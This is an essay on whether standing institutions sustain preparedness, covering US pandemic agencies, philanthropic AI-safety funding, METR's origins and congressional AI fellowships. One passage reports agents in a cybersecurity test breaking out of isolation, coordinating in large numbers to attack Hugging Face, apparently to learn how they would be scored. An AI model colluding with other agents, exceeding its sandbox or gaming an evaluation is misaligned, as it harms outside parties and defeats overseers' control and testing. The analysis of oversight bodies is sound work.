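The Strategic National Stockpile is a federal reserve of drugs and medical equipment. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic its managers sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, which are masks that filter fine particles, and the government never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million that had not expired. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services thought a severe pandemic could require up to 3.5 billion in a year, so the stockpile had about a third of one percent of what might be needed.

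The stockpile received roughly half a billion dollars a year during this period. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade nearly half of that had gone to anthrax vaccines from Emergent, the same company that ran the Baltimore plant. This looks more like narrowing than neglect, because the agency kept its budget and warehouses but prepared mostly for terrorism, which had frightened people in 2001. Its managers could reasonably argue that no hospital would buy anthrax vaccine, while hospitals normally buy their own masks. That argument fails in a pandemic, because hospitals everywhere need masks at the same time.

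BARDA knew about the mask problem and paid a contractor to design a machine that could make up to 1.5 million N95s a day. The contractor finished the design in 2018, but the government did not pay to have the machine built.

The difference between the masks and the vaccine research is partly physical. Masks expire after about five years and take up a lot of space, while a method for making vaccines is preserved in papers, patents and the people who use it. Private investors also paid to maintain Moderna's platform because the company wanted it for other products, while only the government had much reason to stockpile a billion masks.

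### Pandemic staff at the White House

Preparedness also depends on the capacity to coordinate the CDC, the Pentagon and the border agencies, which do not take orders from one another. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, President Obama's National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president, set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense. No statute required it. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's new national security adviser, merged it into a directorate dealing with weapons of mass destruction, and Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had led the global health directorate, left.

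Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, argued in 2020 that it had kept the staff's expertise and that the NSC had become too large. Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate under Obama, argued that the White House had lost a leader whose main job was to notice outbreaks and get other agencies to act. Nobody can know whether such a leader would have changed the response in February 2020.

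The fate of Obama's written plans is better evidence. His staff prepared a playbook for responding to a dangerous new disease, and the Trump administration was briefed on it in its first year. According to Politico's reporting, retold in SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), officials set it aside and forgot it. The playbook survived, as defenders of standing bodies say files and drafts do when public attention falls, but the people who would have used it had not asked for it and did not feel bound by it.

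President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. In December 2022 Congress went further and created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) through the PREVENT Pandemics Act. The Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* calls the act the first set of cross-cutting reforms of pandemic policy after COVID-19 began.

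Accounts of the office's size differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, while the CNN reporter Brenda Goodman put it at about 20. A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, gives more than 20 and says six remained when Trump returned in January 2025. The last had left by the end of June. NOTUS and the former leader also disagree about Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who resigned that summer. NOTUS reported that he had been appointed to lead the office, but the former leader wrote that he had run only the NSC's biosecurity team.

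OPPR then had no staff for about a year. In early July 2026, after a record measles outbreak and with a large Ebola epidemic spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, in charge of the office. Brenner, who is on loan from HHS, was its only official. The NSC also brought back Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, and that Brenner had come to help with the outbreaks. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as director in November, but the post of global health security coordinator was vacant.

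### What the law secured when nobody was appointed

Under the 2022 statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, the office's director has many duties. These include advising the president, coordinating federal departments, leading a working group that must meet regularly, and sending Congress a report on biological threats every two years. Counting from the dates in the law, a report was due on June 29, 2026, but the office had no staff at that time.

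The law sets no penalty for missing a report. It allows the director to appoint up to 25 employees but sets no minimum, and it gives no deadline for filling a vacancy in the director's post. The Senate does not confirm the director, so senators have no confirmation hearing at which to ask why the office is empty. ASPR's head does need Senate confirmation, but that post has also been vacant. The White House announced Sean Kaufman as its nominee in April 2026, according to ASTHO's *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026), and KFF's November list had him only as principal deputy.

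A study like Lewis's would count OPPR as still existing throughout the year it had no staff. In 2018 the president's appointees emptied a unit that had not been created by statute, and in 2025 the same president's appointees emptied one that had, so the law did not protect the staff.

The law did make it easier to start again, since the president could fill the office in a week, without a bill or a reorganization. It also gave outsiders something specific to complain about. Goodman reported in early 2025 that the administration had not staffed an office Congress had created, and American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, asked for records on the preparedness director's role. But the White House filled the post only when several outbreaks were under way, which suggests that they prompted the appointment more than the legal duty did.

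Experienced staff are the hardest part of preparedness capacity to restore. OPPR's staff left a new playbook with the NSC. One former official told NOTUS they thought the current staff had looked at it but were not necessarily following it. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later the White House had not issued them. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

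### Reports and treaties without an army of inspectors

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to tell governments how ready the world was. In its first annual report, in September 2019, the board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The report did not lead governments to prepare in those three months, and few people outside the field had heard of it until the pandemic drew attention to it. The board still publishes reports, but it has no power over anyone's budget.

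The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, advises poorer countries and helps them pay for laboratories, disease tracking and training. Donors had promised about $2 billion by 2023. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance.

Governments started negotiating a pandemic treaty in late 2021, while COVID-19 was still filling hospitals. The WHO's assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, without its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

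WHO member states disagree about what countries should get in return for sharing pathogen samples and genetic data. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that richer countries wanted users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. Poorer countries objected that nobody could then hold a company to a promise to share its vaccine. Negotiators missed their first target date of May 2026 and ended a ninth meeting on November 13. They plan three more sessions before the next assembly in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

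Governments might never have started if they had waited for calmer times, but they left the part that requires concessions from them until after the peak. *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026) reported that the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, used the Ebola epidemic as an argument when the November talks opened, but the epidemic has not ended the deadlock.

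### BARDA drops mRNA

In 2025 BARDA kept its statute and its place in HHS but gave up much of the work that had helped produce the COVID-19 vaccines. In May HHS cancelled about $766 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains. On August 5 it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 more mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million according to The Lion's *FDA panel approves first mRNA flu vaccine; final decision in August* (2026).

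Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that one mutation in a virus could make an mRNA vaccine useless, and that the government should fund vaccines made from whole viruses instead. He was partly right, because COVID-19 vaccines became much worse at preventing infection as the virus changed. But they continued to prevent many severe cases, and manufacturers could update them quickly. According to the article in The Lion that reported his argument, producing a flu vaccine takes six to eight months in eggs and one to two months with mRNA. In the first months of a pandemic, that difference could matter more than how long protection lasts.

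Some of the cuts went beyond mRNA. Vaxart (2026), which is developing a COVID-19 vaccine pill based on a modified adenovirus, reported that on the same day BARDA had ordered it to partially terminate its trial. The trial enrolled about half as many people as planned, and the funding available for it fell by about $116 million, to $345 million.

The bird flu vaccine survived because another standing body funded it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund that governments and foundations launched in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic, promised Moderna up to $54.3 million. That is about 7 percent of what HHS withdrew, though it covers less work. By April 2026 Moderna had begun a trial with about 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain, according to HealthDay's *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026). That summer the FDA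 approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, the first of its kind (CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*). This gives the company a commercial reason to keep the technology whatever BARDA does.

BARDA spent years building this capacity, but because it consisted of contracts, a new health secretary could cancel much of it within months. Companies that think an election can end a project halfway through may also ask for better terms next time or decline to take part.

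### What would settle it

Preparedness agencies kept some capacity between pandemics, mainly research that companies and scientists also wanted for other reasons. They were much worse at keeping supplies, local staff and a coordinating team in the White House. As far as anyone has measured, they did not keep the public interested in pandemics. These conclusions rest on a few cases that are known because something went very right or very wrong.

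The state grants offer a better test. Their formula gives every state a minimum plus an amount based on its population, so small states get more per person regardless of how worried their residents are. In 2002 Alaska received about $10 per resident and Alabama about $3.30. If preparedness money preserves capacity, states that received more per person should have found their first COVID-19 cases sooner and tested more people in March 2020. Researchers would have to allow for small states being more rural and more expensive to serve, which is a serious complication in Alaska.

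They should also measure performance directly, because scores based on plans and institutions can be misleading. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries for preparedness and put the United States first, but the United States then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. Small outbreaks happen every year, and how quickly a health department identifies one and traces its source would be a better measure of preparedness than whether it has a plan.

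To measure attention, researchers would need to use the same method as for climate conferences, counting articles about pandemics in months without a major outbreak and checking whether the monitoring board's reports raise the number. A yearly count of specialists at BARDA, ASPR and the White House would be a very useful measure of capacity inside government and would take little effort. A former leader and two news organizations disagreed about the size of OPPR's staff, even though it was about twenty people at most.

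## Whether private money carried AI risk from 2016 to 2021

When public interest in AI risk faded after 2015, no government had an agency whose job was to keep working on it. Nonprofits, universities and AI companies did the work, and philanthropists paid for much of it. Philanthropic funding grew in those years, although it should have disappeared if standing bodies depend on public attention, as sceptics say. Most of the money, however, came from one married couple.

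### The grants, year by year

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). By July, 37 research groups had shared about $7 million (Fortune 2015). Open Philanthropy, a grant maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, had put $1,186,000 into the same round. The grant maker gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

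AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated how much organizations spent on reducing the risk from AI smarter than people. In 2014 the total was $1.75 million, nearly all of it at two places, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. But many academic grants were due to end in 2018, and the article warned of a possible "funding cliff".

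Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and its grants soon exceeded Musk's. The table totals ten of them, which went to FLI, FHI, MIRI, OpenAI and two university centers. Because several ran for three or five years, the third column spreads each grant evenly over its term, starting with the year of the award. Grants with no stated term count in full in their first year. The last column gives other people's estimates of spending across the whole field.

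| Year | Awarded in these ten grants | The same money spread over each grant's term | Estimated spending by the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.1 million | $1.6 million | $6.6 million |
| 2017 | $35.7 million | $14.4 million | $9.1 million (forecast) |
| 2018 | none | $12.4 million | no estimate |
| 2019 | $55.0 million | $23.4 million | about $40 million |
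| 2020 | none | $12.1 million | $10–50 million |
| 2021 | $58.9 million | $34.4 million | no estimate |

The estimates for 2019 and 2020 come from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord, as reported in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The ten grants are a minimum for total funding, which did not stop in 2018 or 2020. The list leaves out many smaller awards, about $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020, and money that Open Philanthropy filed under other headings, including a 2018 grant to FHI of up to £13.4 million and a series of small grants to FLI.

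In the 2017 row, one funder's grants exceed the forecast for the whole field because AI Impacts published the forecast in February, a month before Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. One year's payment alone was more than that forecast. Most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable, though, so counting all $30 million as safety money would be a mistake.

Of the $156.9 million in the ten grants, 65 percent went to one think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and 19 percent went to OpenAI. The other grants made up 16 percent, or about $25 million.

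No source gives Open Philanthropy's exact share of the money in the trough, but it is possible to get close. In 2019 its payments under these grants alone were nearly 60 percent of the estimated $40 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also gives totals for the four main funds from the start of each to about 2024:

- Open Philanthropy, $336 million
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, $53 million
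- the FTX Future Fund, $32 million
- the Long-Term Future Fund, $10 million

These add up to $431 million, and Open Philanthropy's $336 million is 78 percent of that. About $132 million of its figure went to OpenAI and CSET, assuming the figure includes everything filed under AI. Without those grants, its share is $204 million out of $299 million, or 68 percent. Both percentages leave out company spending, most academic grants and gifts from individuals. For 2024, a table in the comments on the same article gives Open Philanthropy's share as $63.6 million out of $111.2 million, or 57 percent.

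### What the money kept going

The grant round Musk funded included £1 million for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a Cambridge research center. The University of Oxford expected the money to make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than humans (*Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* there. Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $1,995,425 (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). A group at FHI under the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied how governments might handle advanced AI. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit.

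MIRI was the largest technical research group on AI risk in 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Staff at Open Philanthropy disagreed with some of MIRI's research directions, found the quality of its output hard to judge, and worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and then $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017).

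Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. The center studies, among other things, how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 with $12 million over five years.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), led by Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research organization. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million in 2019, another $8 million at the start of 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET said it had grown to more than 50 full-time staff and published more than 120 reports, which covered Chinese technology, computer chips and the AI workforce as well as the dangers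 of AI. A defender of standing bodies could call CSET this period's best example of expertise that was ready before officials asked for it. It is a weaker example of sustained concern about catastrophe, because catastrophe was only part of its subject.

### From the grants to METR

By 2023 governments and companies were hiring from these organizations. Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, became White House special adviser on AI and worked on Biden's 2023 executive order. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had helped start GovAI, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute.

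METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 and Open Philanthropy later funded. Christiano had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Beth Barnes, also from OpenAI, set up the team to test whether AI models could do dangerous things without human help, such as copying themselves to other computers. The team ran these tests on GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the team $325,000 that year, and the team became a separate nonprofit in December. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

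In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Redwood Research, another nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, published its own report on the same day.

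When an incident happened, outside specialists who had spent years on the right question could report within weeks, as defenders of standing bodies would predict. But Barnes and Christiano had learned much of their trade inside OpenAI, so company money also deserves some credit for METR. Starting from people who became well known and looking back is also a biased method, because it leaves out every grantee who gave up and took another job. METR has no legal power to inspect anything, so a company can limit what METR sees.

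### Whether the field would have grown anyway

AI systems improved rapidly after 2016, and companies became rich enough to hire as many safety researchers as they wanted. A skeptic could therefore argue that the AI safety field would have looked much the same in 2023 if Open Philanthropy had spent its money on other causes.

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy's money made a difference concerns the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Russell already had about $2.1 million from the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon's research agency and the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but most of it was already committed. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) reported that he would not announce a new center without substantial extra money, and that no other large funder was in sight. He had applied to the National Science Foundation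 for $7–10 million, but competition was strong and the decision was months away. Without Open Philanthropy, he would probably have continued his research and opened the center later or never. A funder has a reason to say that nobody else would have paid, although Berkeley staff checked the page before it was published.

CSET depended even more on Open Philanthropy. According to Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019), CSET's second foundation donor gave $2 million, about a fiftieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. MIRI would have survived without Open Philanthropy because it had its own supporters. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, several people who had made money from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017, and an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million in 2021.

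The case that company money sustained work on AI risk is strongest for technical research. According to AI Impacts, companies accounted for $1.6 million of the $6.6 million spent in 2016, or 24 percent. DeepMind had three or four safety researchers at the end of that year. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training a system on people's judgments of its behavior, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. The method came out of safety research, but it was also useful to a company selling a chatbot. Like the mRNA vaccine platform, it would probably have survived on commercial interest alone.

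Companies had much less reason to pay for outsiders who test their models or for think tanks that propose regulation. They can also close their own safety teams, as OpenAI did in May 2024 with the "superalignment" team it had announced the previous July and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that safety teams at four companies cost about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million), when Open Philanthropy was spending about $46 million. The company figure is rough because it relies on guesses about team sizes, and it may be too low because it leaves out most of the computing.

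Several important researchers also left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, as AI Impacts noted in 2017. Foundations had in effect trained some of the companies' first safety staff. It's hard to say whether the companies would have found equally good people elsewhere, but perhaps they would, since they were hiring only a handful in 2017.

Surveys of how people entered the field do not settle whether private money sustained work on AI risk. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people who were working on the long-term future, including AI risk, or seemed likely to do so. Many credited books and essays, the 80,000 Hours website or people they knew. These answers explain what persuaded people, but a student convinced by *Superintelligence* in 2015 would still have needed a paid job in 2018. Open Philanthropy also chose whom to survey, which would tend to favor the routes it already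 knew about.

AI safety may have been short of good projects rather than money. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* argued that funders could probably have given away more than existing groups were able to use if there had been enough good projects. In that case, another million dollars would have made little difference, though taking away the first twenty million would still have forced organizations to close.

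FLI's first round, which had nearly 300 applicants for 37 grants, allows a better test. A researcher could compare the groups that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed. If both were equally likely to be working on AI safety in 2021, the money had mostly gone to people who would have done the work anyway.

On current evidence, philanthropy probably had little effect on whether AI companies did safety research but a large effect on whether anyone else did.

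### One donor, and one that failed

The small funds gave less protection against a single donor's change of mind than one would expect from their number. In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Most university groups working on AI safety also relied on Open Philanthropy or on donors close to it.

For a few months in 2022, AI safety seemed to have a second large funder. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched its Future Fund in February and had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt on November 11, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Unlike MacArthur's nuclear grantees, who had almost three years' notice, FTX's grantees had none, and some faced demands to return money they had received in the months before the bankruptcy.

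*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted four new grant makers that planned to give $8.5–9.7 million to several causes in 2023. That is less than a third of what the Future Fund had given to AI safety alone in half a year, and donors may have given some of it anyway. The field survived mainly because Open Philanthropy and Tallinn kept funding it. Tallinn's fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023.

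ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, so nonprofits were losing a major funder just as the public began to pay attention. Neither change caused the other, and the sceptics' theory does little to explain a case like this.

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, when AI risk was more prominent than it had ever been. Neither a shortage of money nor a lack of public interest caused the closure. FHI blamed its relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from raising funds and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Oxford has its own view of how the institute was run, and a university may reasonably object to a unit that hires quickly on outside money under rules written for a philosophy department. But FHI had a multimillion-pound grant that it could not spend because the university was the legal employer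 of its staff.

GovAI avoided this by leaving Oxford three years earlier. Its staff gave up the university's name and security in exchange for control of their own hiring. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, by contrast, lost its independence when Congress moved its experts into a larger department. In both cases, belonging to a larger institution weakened a group's position.

### Conflicts of interest

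Open Philanthropy's most contested grant was to OpenAI. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that the main benefit would be a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who would help oversee safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

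Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The published amounts support this, as the earlier grants total a little over $9 million. Because OpenAI did not seem to need the money, Hoffman suspected that it benefited instead from the endorsement of a funder that people worried about AI risk trusted.

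Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI because it thought that, if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only worked on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also said it did not like to provide too much of any organization's budget, and that this was less of a problem with OpenAI, which had other income, than with its other AI grantees.

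Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, but it is less clear whether Karnofsky changed anything there. In a discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter observed that any single board member's influence is hard to show. The commenter also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had treated the seat more as a friendly invitation than as something to sell. If so, Open Philanthropy may have paid more for the seat than it needed to.

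Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. That year the Amodeis founded Anthropic, a competitor, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first investors. The two largest funders of AI safety nonprofits therefore had a financial interest in one of the companies those nonprofits study. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. None of this shows that a grantee softened a report. But a researcher who expects to need another grant, or a job at the company, may choose a different subject, which is harder to detect. Publishing the relationships, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017, lets outsiders look for such influence but does not remove it.

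### The donors of 2026

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects donations in 2026 to be much higher than in 2025. Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its donations, Macroscopic, a smaller funder, is more than tripling its own, and Longview Philanthropy seems to have tripled its giving already. But apart from the new OpenAI Foundation, the large funders are all long established in the field. Four years of headlines about AI have brought in few wealthy donors who were not already worried about the risk. The bulletin describes Coefficient Giving as the biggest funder "by far", still relying mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna's money but looking for more donors to work with.

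Money for AI risk has thus followed public attention less closely than one might expect. It did not fall much when attention was low, and there was no rush of new donors when attention peaked. The amount has depended on how a few people judged the danger and how much their shares were worth.

The OpenAI Foundation could change the balance. It owns about 26 percent of OpenAI's business, a stake worth roughly $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Its early grants included $40.5 million for nonprofits working on civic engagement and job training, or about 0.03 percent of that value. Don Howard, who runs a California foundation, called the grants embarrassingly small.

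Larger AI safety grants from the foundation would reduce the field's dependence on one couple. But they would be awkward for the groups that most need to be independent, because the foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's. METR, for example, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It would have to decide whether a grant from the foundation, OpenAI's largest charitable shareholder, counts as payment from an AI company.

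## Whether legislative staff and fellowships carry AI expertise

In 2022 Open Philanthropy started paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices as well as at think tanks. A senator votes on hundreds of subjects and relies on aides to know most of them in detail. If the aides who learned about AI in 2023 leave before the next peak of attention, their successors will have to learn the subject from the beginning.

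### How Congress forgets

A member of the House can employ 18 permanent staff, a limit that dates from the 1970s. The average district's population has grown by more than half since then. Many of the 18 answer letters or help constituents with passports and benefits, so typically only three or four work on legislation. House committees employ more specialists, but the Republican majority that closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 also cut committee staff by about a third, and staffing has never fully recovered.

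House offices have had to pay staff at least $45,000 a year since September 2022. The legislative assistants who cover most policy subjects were then earning roughly $60,000, far less than an AI engineer. About two-thirds of congressional staff surveyed in 2017 expected to leave Congress within five years. The data firm LegiStorm found that House staff turnover in 2021 was the highest in at least two decades.

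Files do not make up for this turnover. Committee records belong to the House, but members own their papers. When a member loses an election, the notes on why the last AI bill failed may leave Congress with the member.

### How a fellowship works

A fellowship gives an office an expert whose salary someone else pays. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress this way since 1973, and in the summer of 2023 it added an AI group. One of its fellows, Wagstaff, was a machine learning researcher who had worked at NASA for 19 years. She interviewed with a panel on August 15, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30, where she became AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona (Wagstaff 2026). The group's six fellows went to five senators' offices and the Senate Banking Committee for a year, according to Akin Gump's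 *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). AAAS could move this fast because it already had a fellowship program, but it created the AI group only after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent.

TechCongress, a nonprofit started in 2015, works only with Congress. It chooses fellows and helps each one pick a congressional office, where they report to a senior aide and do much the same work as other staff (TechCongress 2026). It also ran a one-time AI Safety Fellowship, according to *What I Learned From One Year Interning at TechCongress* (You).

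The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022, places people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works. They then talk to offices that might want them, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. Most earned $105,000 a year plus a health insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that Horizon attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

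Fellows can do nearly everything other aides do, including writing bills. Lars Erik Schönander, a TechCongress fellow with the Senate Small Business Committee in 2024, spent most of his policy research time drafting and redrafting legislation. He also analyzed data on federal research grants, because Congress had few people who could. Crystal Grant, an earlier fellow with Senator Elizabeth Warren, worked on three bills that were never introduced, but had more success with oversight letters to agencies. TechCongress says its fellows helped organize the Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

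### How many stay

TechCongress says it had placed nearly 140 people by the summer of 2026. According to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of the first 130, or about 27 percent, became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress also says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, but many of them go to agencies, so only the 27 percent figure measures how many Congress keeps. Even that may be too high, because some of the 35 may have left since.

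In a 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more. Over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reposted Horizon's call for applicants. "Policy" could include think tanks, so the 90 percent figure does not show how many stay in government or in Congress.

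A fellow who moves to the Commerce Department or a think tank may still be useful to Congress, as the nonprofits that supplied staff to Biden's White House were useful to it. But the congressional office the fellow left has to find another expert. In a case study of TechCongress, Siegel Family Endowment (2023) called fellowships an effective way to bring in expertise but inefficient to sustain for long, and recommended making it easier for fellows to become permanent staff. Zwetsloot also said government needs this expertise permanently and in-house.

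### One funder's fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

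Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that these fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing would protect the leading companies, two of which had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. A strict version of that rule would have kept Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI policy, which is what the offices wanted them for.

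Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organization had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. He rejected the suggestion that money from AI companies motivated it. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer them to particular offices. In an August 2022 document that the article also cited, Open Philanthropy said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Even so, people who already worried about catastrophe were probably more likely to apply.

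The article shows that the fellows had access, but not that they changed what the senators did. Senator Todd Young's office said its Horizon fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and research. That fellow later got a permanent job with the committee. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, which Congress has not passed. Horizon's fellows have also worked on subjects far from human extinction, such as checking AI tools for unfair treatment. A better test of their influence would compare the bills and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

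Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that technology companies were also helping to pay the AAAS fellows. AAAS said that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money for the AI group (*MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, Asia Business Daily). These companies had a more direct interest in AI law than a foundation did. TechCongress says it takes no corporate money and gets no more than 25 percent of its budget from any one funder. Of the three, this looks like the best protection against funders' influence, provided enough foundations want to contribute.

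David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, asked for full disclosure of who was behind Horizon's fellows. That information is still hard to get. Zwetsloot would not say what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list about $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust in 2024 and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts from which donors recommend gifts, so the filings don't show who the donors were.

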